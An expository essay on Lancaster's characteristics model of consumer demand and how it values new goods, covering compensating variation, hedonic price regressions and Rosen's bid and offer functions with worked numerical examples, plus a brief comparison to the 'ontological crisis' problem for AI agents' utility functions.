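# Characteristics models of consumer demand as a precedent for valuing unforeseen goods

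## Why are new goods a problem for a theory of preference?

In characteristics models of consumer demand, people value goods for their properties. A car is treated as a bundle of properties such as speed, comfort and running cost, and a buyer's preference for the car follows from her preferences over those properties. Kelvin Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966) gave the idea its general form. Economists have since used it to estimate what a product is worth to people who have never had the chance to buy it.

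Official statistics depend on such estimates. In their introduction to *The Economics of New Goods*, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Robert Gordon (1996) ask the reader to imagine spending a thousand dollars from either the 1893 or the 1993 Sears catalogue. According to the official price indexes, a household in 1993 needed more than ten times the income of a household in 1893 to live equally well. Bresnahan and Gordon think most people would name a much lower figure, perhaps three, five or seven times, because the later catalogue contains so much that nobody could buy in 1893. The gap matters for the federal budget because many American benefits and parts of the tax code are tied to the consumer price index. If that index had grown one percentage point a year more slowly, the cumulative federal deficit from 1996 to 2005 would have been $634 billion smaller.

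The usual measure of a good's worth in this literature is the *compensating variation*, the sum of money that would make up for a buyer's loss of access to the good. For aspirin, it is the amount people would need to put up with their headaches if the drug became prohibitively expensive. The sum varies with circumstances as well as with the person. Bresnahan and Gordon point out that a resident of a spread-out suburb would miss the car far more than her grandparents would have, because they could walk to the shops and met their neighbors on the way. Finding the sum for any one person requires a theory of preference, because an economist has to know how she ranks life with the good against life without it but with more money.

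### Preferences over a fixed list

Standard consumer theory starts from a person's ranking of bundles, where a bundle is a list of quantities (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), one for each of n goods. Her preferences are *complete* if, for any two bundles, she prefers one or is indifferent. They are *transitive* if, whenever she finds a at least as good as b and b at least as good as c, she also finds a at least as good as c. Economists usually add *continuity*, which roughly rules out sudden jumps in the ranking between nearly identical bundles.

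Gérard Debreu proved in 1959 that, under these conditions and some technical ones, a person has a continuous utility function U that gives every bundle a number, with higher numbers for bundles she prefers. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, illustrates this with a woman called Jill, who writes her alternatives on lined paper, putting better ones on higher lines and those between which she is indifferent on the same line. She can number the lines however she likes, as long as higher lines get higher numbers. Utility in this sense marks an alternative's place in her ranking. It does not measure pleasure or usefulness, and Jill does not try to accumulate it.

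In this theory, a person with income y, facing prices p₁ to pₙ, buys the bundle with the highest U among those she can afford, meaning those for which p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ ≤ y. By observing what people buy as prices and incomes vary, economists can estimate the ranking behind the purchases and then predict, say, how much less butter people will buy when its price rises.

All of this takes the list of n goods as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that logicians assume every preference relation ranges over a specified set of items. The list must therefore be specified before the goods can be ranked, and the axioms don't cover what happens when the list gets longer.

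### Lancaster's complaint

Suppose someone invents a new good. Every bundle now has n+1 entries, but U is defined only for bundles of n goods, so the consumer needs a new utility function, V. Lancaster complained that even an economist who knew U completely could infer nothing about V from it.

Perfect knowledge of a consumer's preferences over existing goods does not reveal how she would value a new one. Suppose Ana buys only bread and tea, and an economist has observed her choices at every combination of prices and income, so he knows her ranking U(b, t) perfectly. Then radio arrives. Her new utility function might be V = U(b, t) + k·r, where r is hours of radio and k is some number. If k is zero, Ana would not give up any bread for radio, whereas if k is large, she would give up most of her tea. Both preference rankings are complete, transitive and continuous, and both fit every purchase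 she has ever made, because V equals U when the bundle contains no radio. The old ranking orders only those bundles, so it cannot determine k. Preference logicians call this kind of incompleteness "multiply resolvable", meaning that the ordering can be extended in more than one way.

Lancaster objected that one way to fit new goods into the theory "has no predictive value". Economists would write the utility function over all possible goods from the start, including those nobody has yet invented, and treat the price of an absent good as infinite. V would then have existed all along, and the arrival of radio would be an ordinary price cut. But while radio has an infinite price, Ana buys none of it whatever k may be, so the economist can learn nothing about k from her behavior. He cannot estimate the part of the function he needs until radio is on sale.

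John Hicks suggested in 1940 that economists treat a missing good as if it had been on sale at a "virtual price" just high enough that nobody wanted it. This method works better once the good has been launched. In *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, Jerry Hausman (1996) applied it to Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal that General Mills introduced in 1989. He estimated a demand curve for the cereal and found that the price at which nobody would buy it was about twice the actual price. From the same curve he could calculate the compensating variation, which is the extra income buyers would need to be equally well off without the cereal. Generalizing from this brand to other new cereals, he estimated that the official price index for cereal might be about 25 percent too high because it ignored new brands. The figure fell to about 20 percent once he allowed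 for a firm's ability to raise the prices of its existing brands when it launches another.

A price index can be finite and sensible even when a new good's virtual price is infinite. Feenstra (1991), in *New goods and index numbers*, showed this for one common form of utility function, which has a constant elasticity of substitution between goods. He used the result to measure price changes for six categories of American imports as new countries began to supply them.

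The enlarged utility function is useful, but Hausman and Feenstra both studied goods that people had already bought. Even for these goods, some difficulties remain. *The Pure Characteristics Demand Model* (Berry and Pakes 2007) points out that sellers rarely charge prices high enough to drive most buyers away. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate the upper part of the demand curve, and the valuation can depend heavily on the shape they assume. Some versions of a later study by Hausman, on mobile phones, implied an infinite gain to consumers. The National Research Council's *New Goods and New Outlets* (2002) raises similar concerns and advises against putting virtual prices into the American consumer price index.

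For prediction before launch, Lancaster's complaint still stands. In his lecture slides, Pakes (2024), in *Background on Demand Systems*, lists the inability to predict demand for new goods as one of two basic problems with models whose utilities attach to products. (The other is that such models have too many parameters to estimate.)

### Tastes for characteristics

Lancaster proposed that people rank bundles of *characteristics* instead of bundles of goods. Characteristics are properties of goods, such as the travel time of a train or the memory size of a computer. A table called the *characteristics map* lists how much of each characteristic each good supplies. The utility function depends on these amounts, and a person's *taste weight* for a characteristic is how much she values one more unit of it. A new good adds a column to the table but leaves the utility function unchanged. Once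 an economist knows how much of each characteristic the new good supplies, he can value it using tastes that people formed on older goods. For example, if radio supplies news and music, and Ana has been buying newspapers and concert tickets, the economist can use those purchases to estimate how much she would value radio.

Even when no goods are new, people's preferences among them depend on the results they want. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. But the same entry notes that the functions linking goods to results are very difficult to determine, which is why many theorists prefer to state preferences directly over descriptions of the world. Lancaster's approach thus replaces an unknown utility function with a characteristics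 map that somebody has to fill in.

### Three ways to be new

How far old tastes reach depends on the way in which a good is new.

A good may be a *new combination* of familiar characteristics. The early car is an example. Bresnahan and Gordon describe horses as able to go anywhere at any time, but slow, dirty and expensive to keep. Railways were fast, and comfortable on longer trips, but inflexible. The car offered much of the railway's speed together with the horse's flexibility. A traveler in 1890 had never seen a car, but she knew both qualities and had often had to give up one for the other. Her choices between horse and train therefore gave some information about what a car would be worth to her.

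A *new level* is an amount of a familiar characteristic outside past experience. A chapter of a manual for price statisticians, the IMF's *Item Substitution, Sample Space, and New Goods*, gives the example of a new car model with a bigger engine, which supplies more of a service that drivers already get. If the engine is more powerful than any that buyers have had before, a forecaster must assume how much they value power beyond the range he has observed. The next fifty horsepower may be worth as much to them as the last fifty, or almost nothing. Bresnahan and Gordon suspected that the extra speed and memory of computers in the 1990s were worth little to the average user, because more complex software used up much of them and gave that user little in return.

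A *new characteristic* is one that no earlier good had. Bresnahan and Gordon suggest the first antibiotic as an example, arguing that no earlier drug could kill bacteria. The forecaster has no taste weight for such a characteristic, so he faces the problem Lancaster complained of, except that the list that has grown is now one of characteristics. Users of the method accept this limit. Pakes claims that characteristics models can predict demand for new goods at least when the new characteristics lie within the span of those already observed, and the IMF manual restricts pricing by characteristics to new goods that are "not entirely new".

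Which of the three labels fits a good depends partly on how the good is described. Radio can count as something wholly new or, as Bresnahan and Gordon put it, as a faster newspaper, a more versatile player piano and a cheaper concert hall with worse sound. They think one can argue either side for almost any groundbreaking product. The National Research Council panel agreed that no sharp line separates new goods from improved ones, but held that mobile phones, home computers and video recorders would be hard to treat as repackaged older goods, however broad the definitions. These positions are closer than they look. If the characteristic is as broad as "health", even the antibiotic supplies more of something that patients had always paid doctors for. But such a broad characteristic is hard to measure, and calling it familiar does little to help an economist who cannot tell how much of it a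 pill supplies.

Other classifications serve other purposes. The economist Walter Oi counted a good as new if it had no close substitute. The IMF manual adopts a distinction between "evolutionary" goods, which are made on much the same production lines as their predecessors, and "revolutionary" goods, which need new ones. This distinction is practical for an office that collects prices from factories. Neither classification depends on whether buyers already have a taste for what the good supplies, which is what matters for prediction.

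### Ontological crises

Artificial intelligence researchers have met a similar problem. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose programmers write its utility function over the states of an ontology they understand, and which later adopts a more accurate ontology. If the new ontology lacks the terms in which its goals are stated, the agent is in an *ontological crisis*. It has to act, but its utility function is not defined over the states it now believes in. In de Blanc's example, an agent schooled in classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, so it is unclear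 what it should try to bring about. People can face the same difficulty. The wiki of the web forum LessWrong gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and with it the terms in which many of her goals made sense.

The new-goods problem resembles the agent's problem in the form of the utility function. The consumer's function assigns numbers to bundles of n goods, and the agent's assigns numbers to the states of its old ontology. When the list of goods or states changes, the consumer or agent must choose among alternatives that have no assigned value, and even complete knowledge of the old function does not by itself supply the missing values. De Blanc proposed mapping the states of the new model back to those of the old, so that the old utilities could carry over. Lancaster instead defined utility over characteristics that old and new goods share. An artificial agent could similarly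 have a utility function over *attributes*, the equivalent of characteristics for outcomes or states of the world, provided that it can still recognize those attributes in its new model.

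## How does Lancaster's model value a new good from existing tastes?

In Lancaster's model, a person uses goods in *consumption activities*, such as cooking a meal or driving to work. These activities yield characteristics, and her utility depends only on those characteristics.

### Goods, activities and characteristics

Let x be the quantities of goods a person buys, y the levels of her activities (no longer her income), and z the amounts of characteristics she gets. Then x = Ay and z = By. Given prices p and income m, she chooses the activity levels that maximize U(z) while keeping her spending, p·x, within m.

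Each activity has a column in both matrices. The column in A lists how much of each good one unit of the activity uses, and the column in B lists how much of each characteristic it yields. If a round of buttered toast takes two slices of bread and ten grams of butter, the toast column of A contains a 2 and a 10. The toast column of B might contain 240 for calories and 6 for grams of protein.

Lancaster called the two matrices together the "consumption technology". In most of his work he simplified it by giving each good its own activity, which makes A unnecessary. In *The Theory of Household Behavior*, Lancaster (1975) writes the result as z = Bx, where B, the characteristics map, has one column for each good and one row for each characteristic.

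Triplett (1976), in *Consumer Demand and Characteristics of Consumption Goods*, illustrates this arrangement with grocery carts. Suppose grocers stopped shelving items and instead sold carts loaded with various assortments, each cart at a single price. Shoppers would still care about the groceries, but they would have to choose among carts. The groceries correspond to characteristics and the carts to goods, so a new good is a cart that holds familiar groceries in a new assortment.

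The Irish theorist W. M. Gorman used this approach before Lancaster. In a 1956 paper on quality differences in the egg market, he treated the grades of egg as different mixtures of the same few characteristics. The paper circulated for more than twenty years before the *Review of Economic Studies* printed it in 1980. By then, most economists associated the idea with Lancaster, who had published two articles on it in 1966. The less technical one, *Change and Innovation in the Technology of Consumption*, appeared in the *American Economic Review*.

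### One map for every buyer

Lancaster made two strong assumptions about the map from goods to characteristics. The first is that it is linear, so twice as much of a good gives twice as much of each of its characteristics, and a collection of goods gives the sum of what its members give separately. The second is that the map is the same for every buyer, which Lancaster's 1971 book calls "universality and objectivity" (quoted in Wierenga 1984, *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model*). For example, a pound of spinach contains the same amount of vitamin C for all buyers, even if some like vitamin C more than others.

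An objective map from goods to characteristics, one that is the same for everyone, makes a forecast possible before launch. A laboratory or an engineer can measure the new good's column once, and the economist can combine it with each buyer's tastes. If every buyer had her own map, the economist would have to ask each of them what she expected to get from a product she had never tried, which is not much easier than asking what she would pay for it.

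An objective map also limits what the theory can explain away. Gary Becker and Richard Muth proposed similar models at about the same time, in which a household uses goods and its own labor to produce the things it wants. Becker later argued, with George Stigler, that apparent changes in taste are usually changes in this household technology. In their view, someone who comes to love a style of music has become better at producing "music appreciation". Ackerman (1997), in *Critiques and Alternatives in Economic Theory*, objects that one can tell this kind of story about any behavior. The objection applies less to Lancaster's version as long as someone can measure the characteristics independently of what people buy.

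Linearity mainly makes the model much easier to use. A single column describes a good in any quantity, and economists can add up the characteristics of any mixture of goods. Finding the cheapest way to obtain given characteristics becomes a problem in linear programming, which the New Palgrave describes as very fashionable among young economists in the 1950s.

The model differs from standard theory only when goods outnumber characteristics. If there are equally many of each, and no good duplicates a mixture of others, every bundle of characteristics corresponds to exactly one bundle of goods. Lancaster shows that the two theories then have the same implications for demand. With more goods than characteristics, a buyer can usually get the same characteristics from several combinations of goods, some of which cost more than others. If the goods have r characteristics, a buyer never needs more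 than r goods. A family may buy more than r, because its members can choose differently. Lancaster draws an example with six goods and two characteristics in which a couple buys four goods, although each partner chooses only two.

### A worked example

Suppose a dollar spent on good A buys 4 units of one characteristic and 1 unit of another, written (4, 1), while a dollar spent on good B buys (1, 4). (A and B now stand for goods, not matrices.) A buyer has $10 to spend, and her utility is U = z₁·z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the amounts of the two characteristics she gets.

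If she spends s dollars on good A and the rest on good B, she gets

z₁ = 4s + (10 − s) = 10 + 3s

z₂ = s + 4(10 − s) = 40 − 3s

The two amounts always add up to 50. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so she spends $5 on each good and gets (25, 25), with a utility of 625.

Now a firm launches good C, which gives (3, 3) per dollar. If she spends all her money on it, she gets (30, 30), with a utility of 900, and no mixture of the three goods does better. She could also get her old bundle of (25, 25) from good C for only $8.33. Access to good C is therefore worth $1.67 to her, since she could pay that much and still be as well off as before the launch.

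The compensating variation for losing good C is a little higher. With only goods A and B, a dollar buys her 2.5 units of each characteristic, so she would need $12, or $2 more than she has, to get back to (30, 30). The two sums differ because $1.67 is measured from her old utility and $2 from her new one.

If good C gave only (2, 2) per dollar, $10 would buy (20, 20). The buyer can get more of both characteristics by splitting her $10 between goods A and B, so neither she nor anyone else who wants more of both would buy good C. Such a good lies inside the *efficiency frontier*, the set of best combinations of characteristics that a given budget can buy.

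A lower price can bring a good onto the frontier. LibreTexts' *Lancaster’s (1966) Characteristics Model*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with apples. A Red Delicious has 1 unit of crispness and 2 of sweetness, a Golden Delicious has 2 and 1, and both cost $6. A Fuji has 2 units of each. At $10, nobody buys the Fuji, because $30 spent on a mixture of the other two gives more of both characteristics than $30 spent on Fujis. At $8 it matches the mixture, and at $7 it is the best choice for people who like a balance of crispness and sweetness.

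The $8 figure is a ceiling on the Fuji's virtual price. Before the first Fuji goes on sale, an economist can calculate it from the map and the prices of the older apples. The only assumption needed about tastes is that people want more of both characteristics.

Below the ceiling, the good's value depends on the buyer. Suppose a second person has $10 and her utility is z₁⁴·z₂, so she cares much more about the first characteristic. Before the launch, she spends everything on good A and gets (40, 10). Afterwards, with good C at (3, 3) per dollar, she spends $6 on good A and $4 on good C and gets (36, 18). Access to good C is worth about 33 cents to her. It is worth nothing to someone who cares only about the first characteristic, because good A supplies more of it per dollar.

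The economist can establish the first buyer's $1.67 from one observed purchase, without knowing the formula for U. A dollar spent on good C buys 6 units of characteristics in total, and a dollar spent on either of the others buys 5. Any mixture of the three goods costing less than $8.33 therefore contains fewer than 50 units. Before the launch, she could have bought the characteristics in any such mixture from goods A and B and had money left over. She chose (25, 25), so she must prefer it, and $8.33 is the least she needs to be as well off as before.

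The economist learns less from the second buyer's purchase, because she would have spent all her money on good A whether she cared somewhat more about the first characteristic or cared about nothing else. From that purchase alone, he can tell only that good C is worth between nothing and $1.67 to her. To narrow the range, he would have to see what she buys at other prices.

### What the calculation takes for granted

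Nobody had to ask either buyer about good C. Its value seems to follow automatically from the map and the old purchases, but only if four conditions hold:

- the economist knows the new good's column of the map;
- his list of characteristics is complete;
- he knows the buyer's utility function in the region that the new good lets her reach;
- goods do not alter one another's characteristics.

A mistake about the column can ruin the forecast. If the economist believes that good C gives (3, 3) per dollar but it really gives (2, 2), he predicts that the first buyer will spend all her money on it, but she buys none. Even if he measures the column correctly, buyers may see the good differently. Ackerman points out that competition forces firms to be efficient but does not force consumers to be, and that someone can go through life buying the wrong goods for what she wants. He takes this as an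 argument for better product labels.

Wierenga deals with mistaken or colored perceptions by adding a step to the model. A buyer's perception of a product is the sum of two parts. One comes from the product's physical properties, through a matrix that converts, say, vitamins and iron into perceived healthiness. The other comes from advertising, consumer education and word of mouth, and may have no physical basis, as with status appeal. For a new good, an economist who has estimated the matrix on older goods can predict the first part, but the second depends on advertising and word of mouth that haven't happened yet.

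The prediction can also be wrong because the list omits a characteristic. Suppose good C is also noisy, and noise has no row in the map because goods A and B are both silent. Even if the economist's figures for the two characteristics he measured are correct, the first buyer will not buy good C if she would pay more than $1.67 to avoid the noise.

The condition on the utility function matters more for some forecasts than for others. The $1.67 depends only on the buyer's choice of (25, 25), which the economist has seen. The $2 compensating variation and the prediction that she will spend all $10 on good C also depend on how she values amounts above 25, and she may never have had so much of both characteristics. If she has no use for more than 25 units of either, she will spend $8.33 on good C and $1.67 on something else. Losing good C would then cost her $1.67, not $2.

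Such limits may be common. According to Ackerman, the economist Tibor Scitovsky thought that nearly all desires for comfort can be satisfied completely, since a person can only be so free of hunger. Scitovsky made exceptions for status and the pleasure of novelty. Lancaster assumed that people always want more of every characteristic, and Ackerman thinks Lancaster's model would have difficulty accommodating Scitovsky's view.

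### Dinner parties and cups of tea

Lancaster knew that goods can alter one another's characteristics. In the first of his 1966 articles, he gave the example of a dinner party, which combines a meal with a social gathering. The party may have nutritional, aesthetic and perhaps intellectual characteristics that differ from those of the meal and the gathering separately. Suppose the meal and the gathering would each supply 5 units of enjoyment alone. Adding them gives 10, but the party might supply 14 because people talk more freely over food, or only 7 because the host spends the evening in the kitchen.

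The activity step of the full model can handle this. The economist treats the dinner party as a separate activity, with a meal and a gathering in its column of A and the party's actual characteristics in its column of B. The simplified model, z = Bx, cannot represent such an activity, and when Lancaster used it in 1975 he said he was considering only goods whose characteristics can be added together.

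Keeping the activity step for a new good takes a lot of information, because the economist needs a column for every way in which people will use the good together with other things. With twenty older goods, the new one can form 20 pairs and 190 groups of three. Most of these combinations will not matter, but there may be nobody who knows beforehand which ones do. An engineer could have learned the early car's speed and comfort by measuring it alone, but would have had more trouble measuring what it offered in combination with a house in the suburbs, since few people had yet tried living that way.

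Reuven Hendler raised a related objection in 1975, in a paper on the limitations of Lancaster's approach. Lancaster's utility function depends only on the total amount of each characteristic, so how these totals are spread across goods makes no difference. Ackerman gives the example of a person with two cups of tea, who can put a little sugar in each or all of it in one. The totals of tea and sugar are the same, so Lancaster's function gives both arrangements the same utility, but few tea drinkers would be indifferent between them. An economist named Lucas made the same criticism, also in 1975.

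Ladd (1978), in *Research on Product Characteristics*, replies that economists lose little by dropping the assumption that utility depends only on the total amount of each characteristic. George Ladd, an agricultural economist at Iowa State University, had developed a characteristics model with his colleague Suvannunt in 1976. Their basic model makes the same assumption, but they showed that its three main hypotheses would still hold if utility also depended on how characteristics were distributed across goods. The hypotheses are that a product's price equals the sum of the values of its characteristics, that demand for a product depends on its characteristics, and that total demand for a characteristic depends on prices and on how much of it each product contains.

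This reply works well for explaining the prices and sales of existing goods, but less well for new ones. If the tea drinker cares which cup the sugar is in, her utility function needs separate entries for sugar in the first cup and sugar in the second. More generally, it needs an entry for each characteristic in each good. LibreTexts writes the utility function this way, with six entries for two characteristics of three fruit juices, although its apple example just adds up crispness and sweetness. A fourth juice would add two more entries, and the buyer's past choices would not show how she values them. This was Lancaster's original complaint about the standard theory. To apply old tastes to a new good, the economist has to assume some rule for how sweetness in the new juice compares with sweetness in the old ones. The simplest is Lancaster's rule that a unit of a characteristic counts the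 same whichever good it comes from.

Wierenga notes that people may also enjoy variety for its own sake, which is not a characteristic of any good, and adds a second term for it to the utility function. The buyer maximizes w·U(z) + (1 − w)·V(x), where V is higher when she spreads her purchases over more goods, and w is the weight she gives to characteristics. The new term depends directly on goods, but this is less of a problem than in the tea example. The formula for V is the same for all goods, so an economist who has estimated w from older purchases can apply the formula to a longer list of goods. If w is below 1, a buyer may want a new vegetable even if its nutrients are identical to those of one she already eats.

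### Unwanted characteristics and maps that bend

Hendler also questioned whether people want more of every characteristic. Lancaster needed this assumption to conclude that nobody buys a good inside the frontier. Suppose a dollar's worth of ordinary coffee gives 4 units of flavor and 1 of caffeine, while a dollar's worth of decaffeinated coffee gives 3 units of flavor and no caffeine. Lancaster's reasoning implies that nobody would buy the decaffeinated coffee, but some people do because they want to avoid caffeine. A characteristic can also change from good to bad as its amount grows. Ackerman gives the example of wine with dinner, which may be pleasant at one glass but not at five.

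Ackerman answers that standard theory has the same problem, since it assumes that no good gives negative satisfaction. This is fair, but the assumption is easier to defend for goods than for characteristics. A person can leave a good she dislikes in the shop, and a shopper in Triplett's imaginary store can throw away the turnips that came with her cart. But a coffee drinker who dislikes caffeine cannot easily remove it and keep the flavor, because both are characteristics of the same good.

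A better answer is to drop the assumption, as Ladd and Suvannunt did. A buyer's taste weight for caffeine can then be negative, and the economist can estimate it from her choices among drinks with different amounts. He can no longer rule out a new good just by comparing columns of the map, because he must also know which characteristics each buyer dislikes. But the new good still adds only a column, and the buyer's existing tastes still apply to it. Of Hendler's two objections, this one does much less harm to the valuation of new goods.

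Lucas also criticized Lancaster's assumption that characteristics add up linearly across goods. Calories do, but many characteristics do not. Owning two cars with a top speed of 100 miles an hour doesn't let someone travel at 200, and a second umbrella keeps off hardly any more rain. Ladd and Suvannunt's model also avoids this assumption. It lets the amount of a characteristic depend on the quantities of goods in any way, and uses the extra amount that one more unit of a good supplies. The economist then needs a curve for each characteristic of a new good instead of a single number. A manufacturer can often find this curve by testing the product, so it is an easier problem than the one with the tea.

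Other critics objected that people do not value measurable properties for their own sake. A driver wants acceleration and has no direct interest in horsepower. Ladd describes a model that he and Martin Zober published in 1977 to meet this objection. In it, goods supply objective characteristics, characteristics supply "consumption services", and utility depends on the services. The extra step helps with new goods if the relation between characteristics and services is stable. An engineer can predict the acceleration of a car that does not yet exist from its power and weight. But if a new design changes the relation, as a new kind of motor might, the economist has to learn it again before using existing tastes to value the car.

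Linearity causes another problem when buyers choose a single version of a product. In the worked example, the first buyer got her balanced bundle by mixing goods A and B. People can mix foods this way, but they can't combine a small car and a large car into a medium-sized one. Lancaster (1990), in *The Economics of Product Variety*, recalls that he distinguished "combinable" from "noncombinable" goods in 1966, and he attributes the difference to the consumption technology, not to preferences. According to *Hedonic price function estimation in economics and marketing* (2010), he argued strongly against assuming that goods are combinable.

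The difference can change a valuation. Suppose the first buyer has to spend her whole $10 on one good. Before the launch, the best she can do is (40, 10) or (10, 40), with a utility of 400. Good C, at (3, 3) per dollar, would give her the same utility for $6.67, so access to it is worth $3.33 to her, twice as much as when she could mix goods. The version that gives only (2, 2) per dollar, which nobody bought when they could mix, would leave her as well off as good A or good B.

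## What do the market prices of characteristics reveal about preferences?

To use Lancaster's model, economists have to know people's tastes for characteristics, but they can rarely watch the same person shop at many different prices. They can more easily get a list of the products on sale, with their prices and specifications. *Hedonic regression* is a statistical method for estimating from such a list how much each characteristic adds to a product's price.

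The method is older than Lancaster's theory. Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2023), in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, trace it to two papers on cars, by A. T. Court in 1939 and Zvi Griliches in 1961. Both suggested measuring inflation by following the price of a fixed set of characteristics. Palmquist (1989), in *Land as a Differentiated Factor of Production*, says that economists applied the method widely from the 1960s, but that it had no theoretical model until Sherwin Rosen (1974) supplied one in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*.

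### A price for each gigabyte

Suppose an economist collects the prices of the laptops on sale, along with their memory and storage, and finds that this formula fits them best:

price = $200 + $20 × gigabytes of memory + $0.50 × gigabytes of storage

Economists call such a formula a *hedonic price function*, which relates a good's market price to its characteristics. The $20 is the *implicit price* of a gigabyte of memory, implicit because no shop sells the gigabyte separately from the laptop.

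A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and 512 gigabytes of storage costs $776. Its maker replaces it with a $1,000 model that has 32 gigabytes of memory and the same storage. The sticker price has risen by 29 percent, but the formula gives a price of $1,096 for the new model's characteristics, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by about 9 percent.

Without this adjustment, a statistical agency has cruder options. *Quality Adjustment at Scale* (Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics treat an item that has disappeared from the shops. If an analyst judges the replacement comparable to the old item, she counts the whole price difference as inflation. If not, she counts none of it, in effect attributing the whole difference to quality. The laptop could therefore enter the index as a 29 percent rise if judged comparable, no change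 if judged not comparable, or a 9 percent fall if the agency makes the adjustment.

The differences can be much larger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI* gives an example in which a 42-inch plasma television priced at $1,250 replaces a 27-inch cathode-ray tube set priced at $250. The bureau estimates from its regression that the plasma set would have cost $1,345 in the previous period, so the index records a 7.1 percent fall in price.

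Not every buyer is better off after such a fall. Suppose a student bought the 16-gigabyte laptop for $776 when she could have had 32 gigabytes for $1,096. She turned down the extra memory at $320, so it was worth at most $320 to her. With the old model gone, she has to pay $224 more. The 9 percent fall describes her best case, a gain of $96 if the memory is worth the full $320 to her. If she has no use for it, she loses $224.

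More generally, Ehrlich and colleagues explain that an index that values the new products at the old price function gives a lower bound on the change in the cost of living. Pakes showed in 2003 that an index that values the old products at the new price function gives an upper bound. Both results assume that the economist knows the true price function.

### Bids and offers

Rosen asked what determines the price function. In his model, each buyer has a *bid function*, which gives the most she would pay for any bundle of characteristics while staying at a given level of utility. If z is the bundle, y her income and u the level of utility, her bid θ is the number that solves

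U(y − θ, z) = u

where the first entry in U is the money she has left for everything else. The slope of the bid function with respect to memory is the value she places on one more gigabyte. If this value is higher than the market charges, she does better by choosing a laptop with more memory, and if it is lower, by choosing one with less. At the laptop she buys, the slope of her bid function therefore equals the slope of the price function.

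Each firm similarly has an *offer function*, which gives the lowest price at which it would sell each bundle while earning a given profit. Its slope is the cost of adding a little more of a characteristic. In equilibrium, the price function lies above the buyers' bid functions and below the firms' offer functions, and it touches each of them at the bundle the buyer or firm has chosen.

The implicit price of a characteristic therefore equals a buyer's marginal value only at the bundle she buys. If a student buys a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and a film editor buys one with 64, both at $20 per gigabyte, then both value one more gigabyte at about $20. An economist cannot infer from this price how much the student would pay for the editor's laptop, or how much the editor would need to be paid to work on the student's.

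Rosen showed that the price function does reveal preferences if all buyers have the same tastes and income but firms have different costs. It then coincides with the buyers' common bid function, so an economist can read off what they would pay for any bundle on the market. If instead all firms have the same costs and buyers differ, the price function coincides with the firms' common offer function and reveals their costs. In real markets, buyers and firms usually both differ.

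Rosen assumed that products, like cars, are noncombinable in Lancaster's sense. If buyers could combine and divide products freely, the price function would have to be a straight line. Since they cannot, the sixty-fourth gigabyte may cost more or less than the sixteenth.

Rosen used the model to study laws that set a minimum quality, at a time when economists disagreed over how compulsory seat belts and air bags should affect the price index for cars. If a law bans laptops with less than 32 gigabytes of memory and the price function stays the same, the editor is unaffected. The student has to spend $1,096 on a laptop she had turned down, so she is worse off unless the extra memory is worth exactly $320 to her. But a hedonic adjustment would show no price change, because it values the extra memory at $320 for everyone. Rosen measured the loss to such a buyer as the payment she would have needed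 to choose the better product while the cheaper one was still on sale.

### From slopes to tastes

Rosen thought that economists could often recover tastes in two steps. They would first estimate the price function and calculate its slope at the bundle each person bought. They would then treat these slopes as if they were ordinary prices and estimate how they vary with the amount of the characteristic and with buyers' incomes, ages and other traits. He noted that the second step is impossible if the price function is a straight line, as in the laptop example, because everyone then faces the same implicit price.

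A curved price function doesn't solve the problem by itself. In 1982, James Brown and Harvey Rosen (not the Rosen of the original model) pointed out that the slopes add no information to the first step. Suppose the implicit price of an extra gigabyte of memory is $10 plus 50 cents for each gigabyte the laptop has. The student with 16 gigabytes faces an implicit price of $18, and the editor with 64 faces $42. If an economist now regresses these prices on memory and on buyers' traits, memory explains them perfectly, and he gets back the formula "$10 plus 50 cents per gigabyte". This is only the slope of the price function he estimated at the start, though he may mistake it for a demand curve. As a demand curve, it would even slope upward, implying that people value an extra gigabyte more the more memory they have.

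In 1987, Dennis Epple and Timothy Bartik separately described another difficulty. When the price function is curved, a buyer's choice of laptop also determines the implicit price she faces. If she has an unusually strong taste for memory that the data do not record, she buys more of it and so faces a different implicit price. An economist may then mistake a difference in taste for a response to price. In an ordinary market, he could avoid this mistake by using differences in sellers' costs, which change prices without changing tastes. But in Rosen's market, people who want a lot of memory tend to buy from firms that are good at supplying it, so sellers' costs are related to buyers' tastes.

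One remedy is to compare several markets or years with different price functions. If tastes stay the same while the price of memory falls from $20 one year to $10 the next, people's purchases in the two years give two points on the same demand curve. But Benkard and Bajari (2004), in *Demand Estimation with Heterogeneous Consumers and Unobserved Product Characteristics*, found that tastes for the characteristics of desktop computers were rising rapidly, probably because the prices of internet access and software were changing. They warn that assuming fixed tastes would probably give poor results for computers. They also mention a solution by Ivar Ekeland, James Heckman and Lars Nesheim, which works only for goods with a single characteristic that the economist can observe.

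Benkard and Bajari assumed more about the form of the utility function. Each person can have her own taste weights, but the economist decides in advance how the value of a characteristic changes with its amount. Bajari and colleagues give an example with logarithms. If a buyer values m gigabytes of memory at a × ln(m) dollars, then her taste weight a is the implicit price multiplied by the amount she bought. At $20 per gigabyte, the taste weight is $320 for the student with 16 gigabytes and $1,280 for the editor with 64.

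The student's value for 16 more gigabytes is then 320 × ln(2), or about $222. When the new laptop replaces her old one and costs $224 more, she is about $2 worse off, even though the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 9 percent. Other formulas fit her purchase equally well. If each extra gigabyte were worth $20 to her, the added memory would be worth $320. If she never used more than 16 gigabytes, it would be worth nothing.

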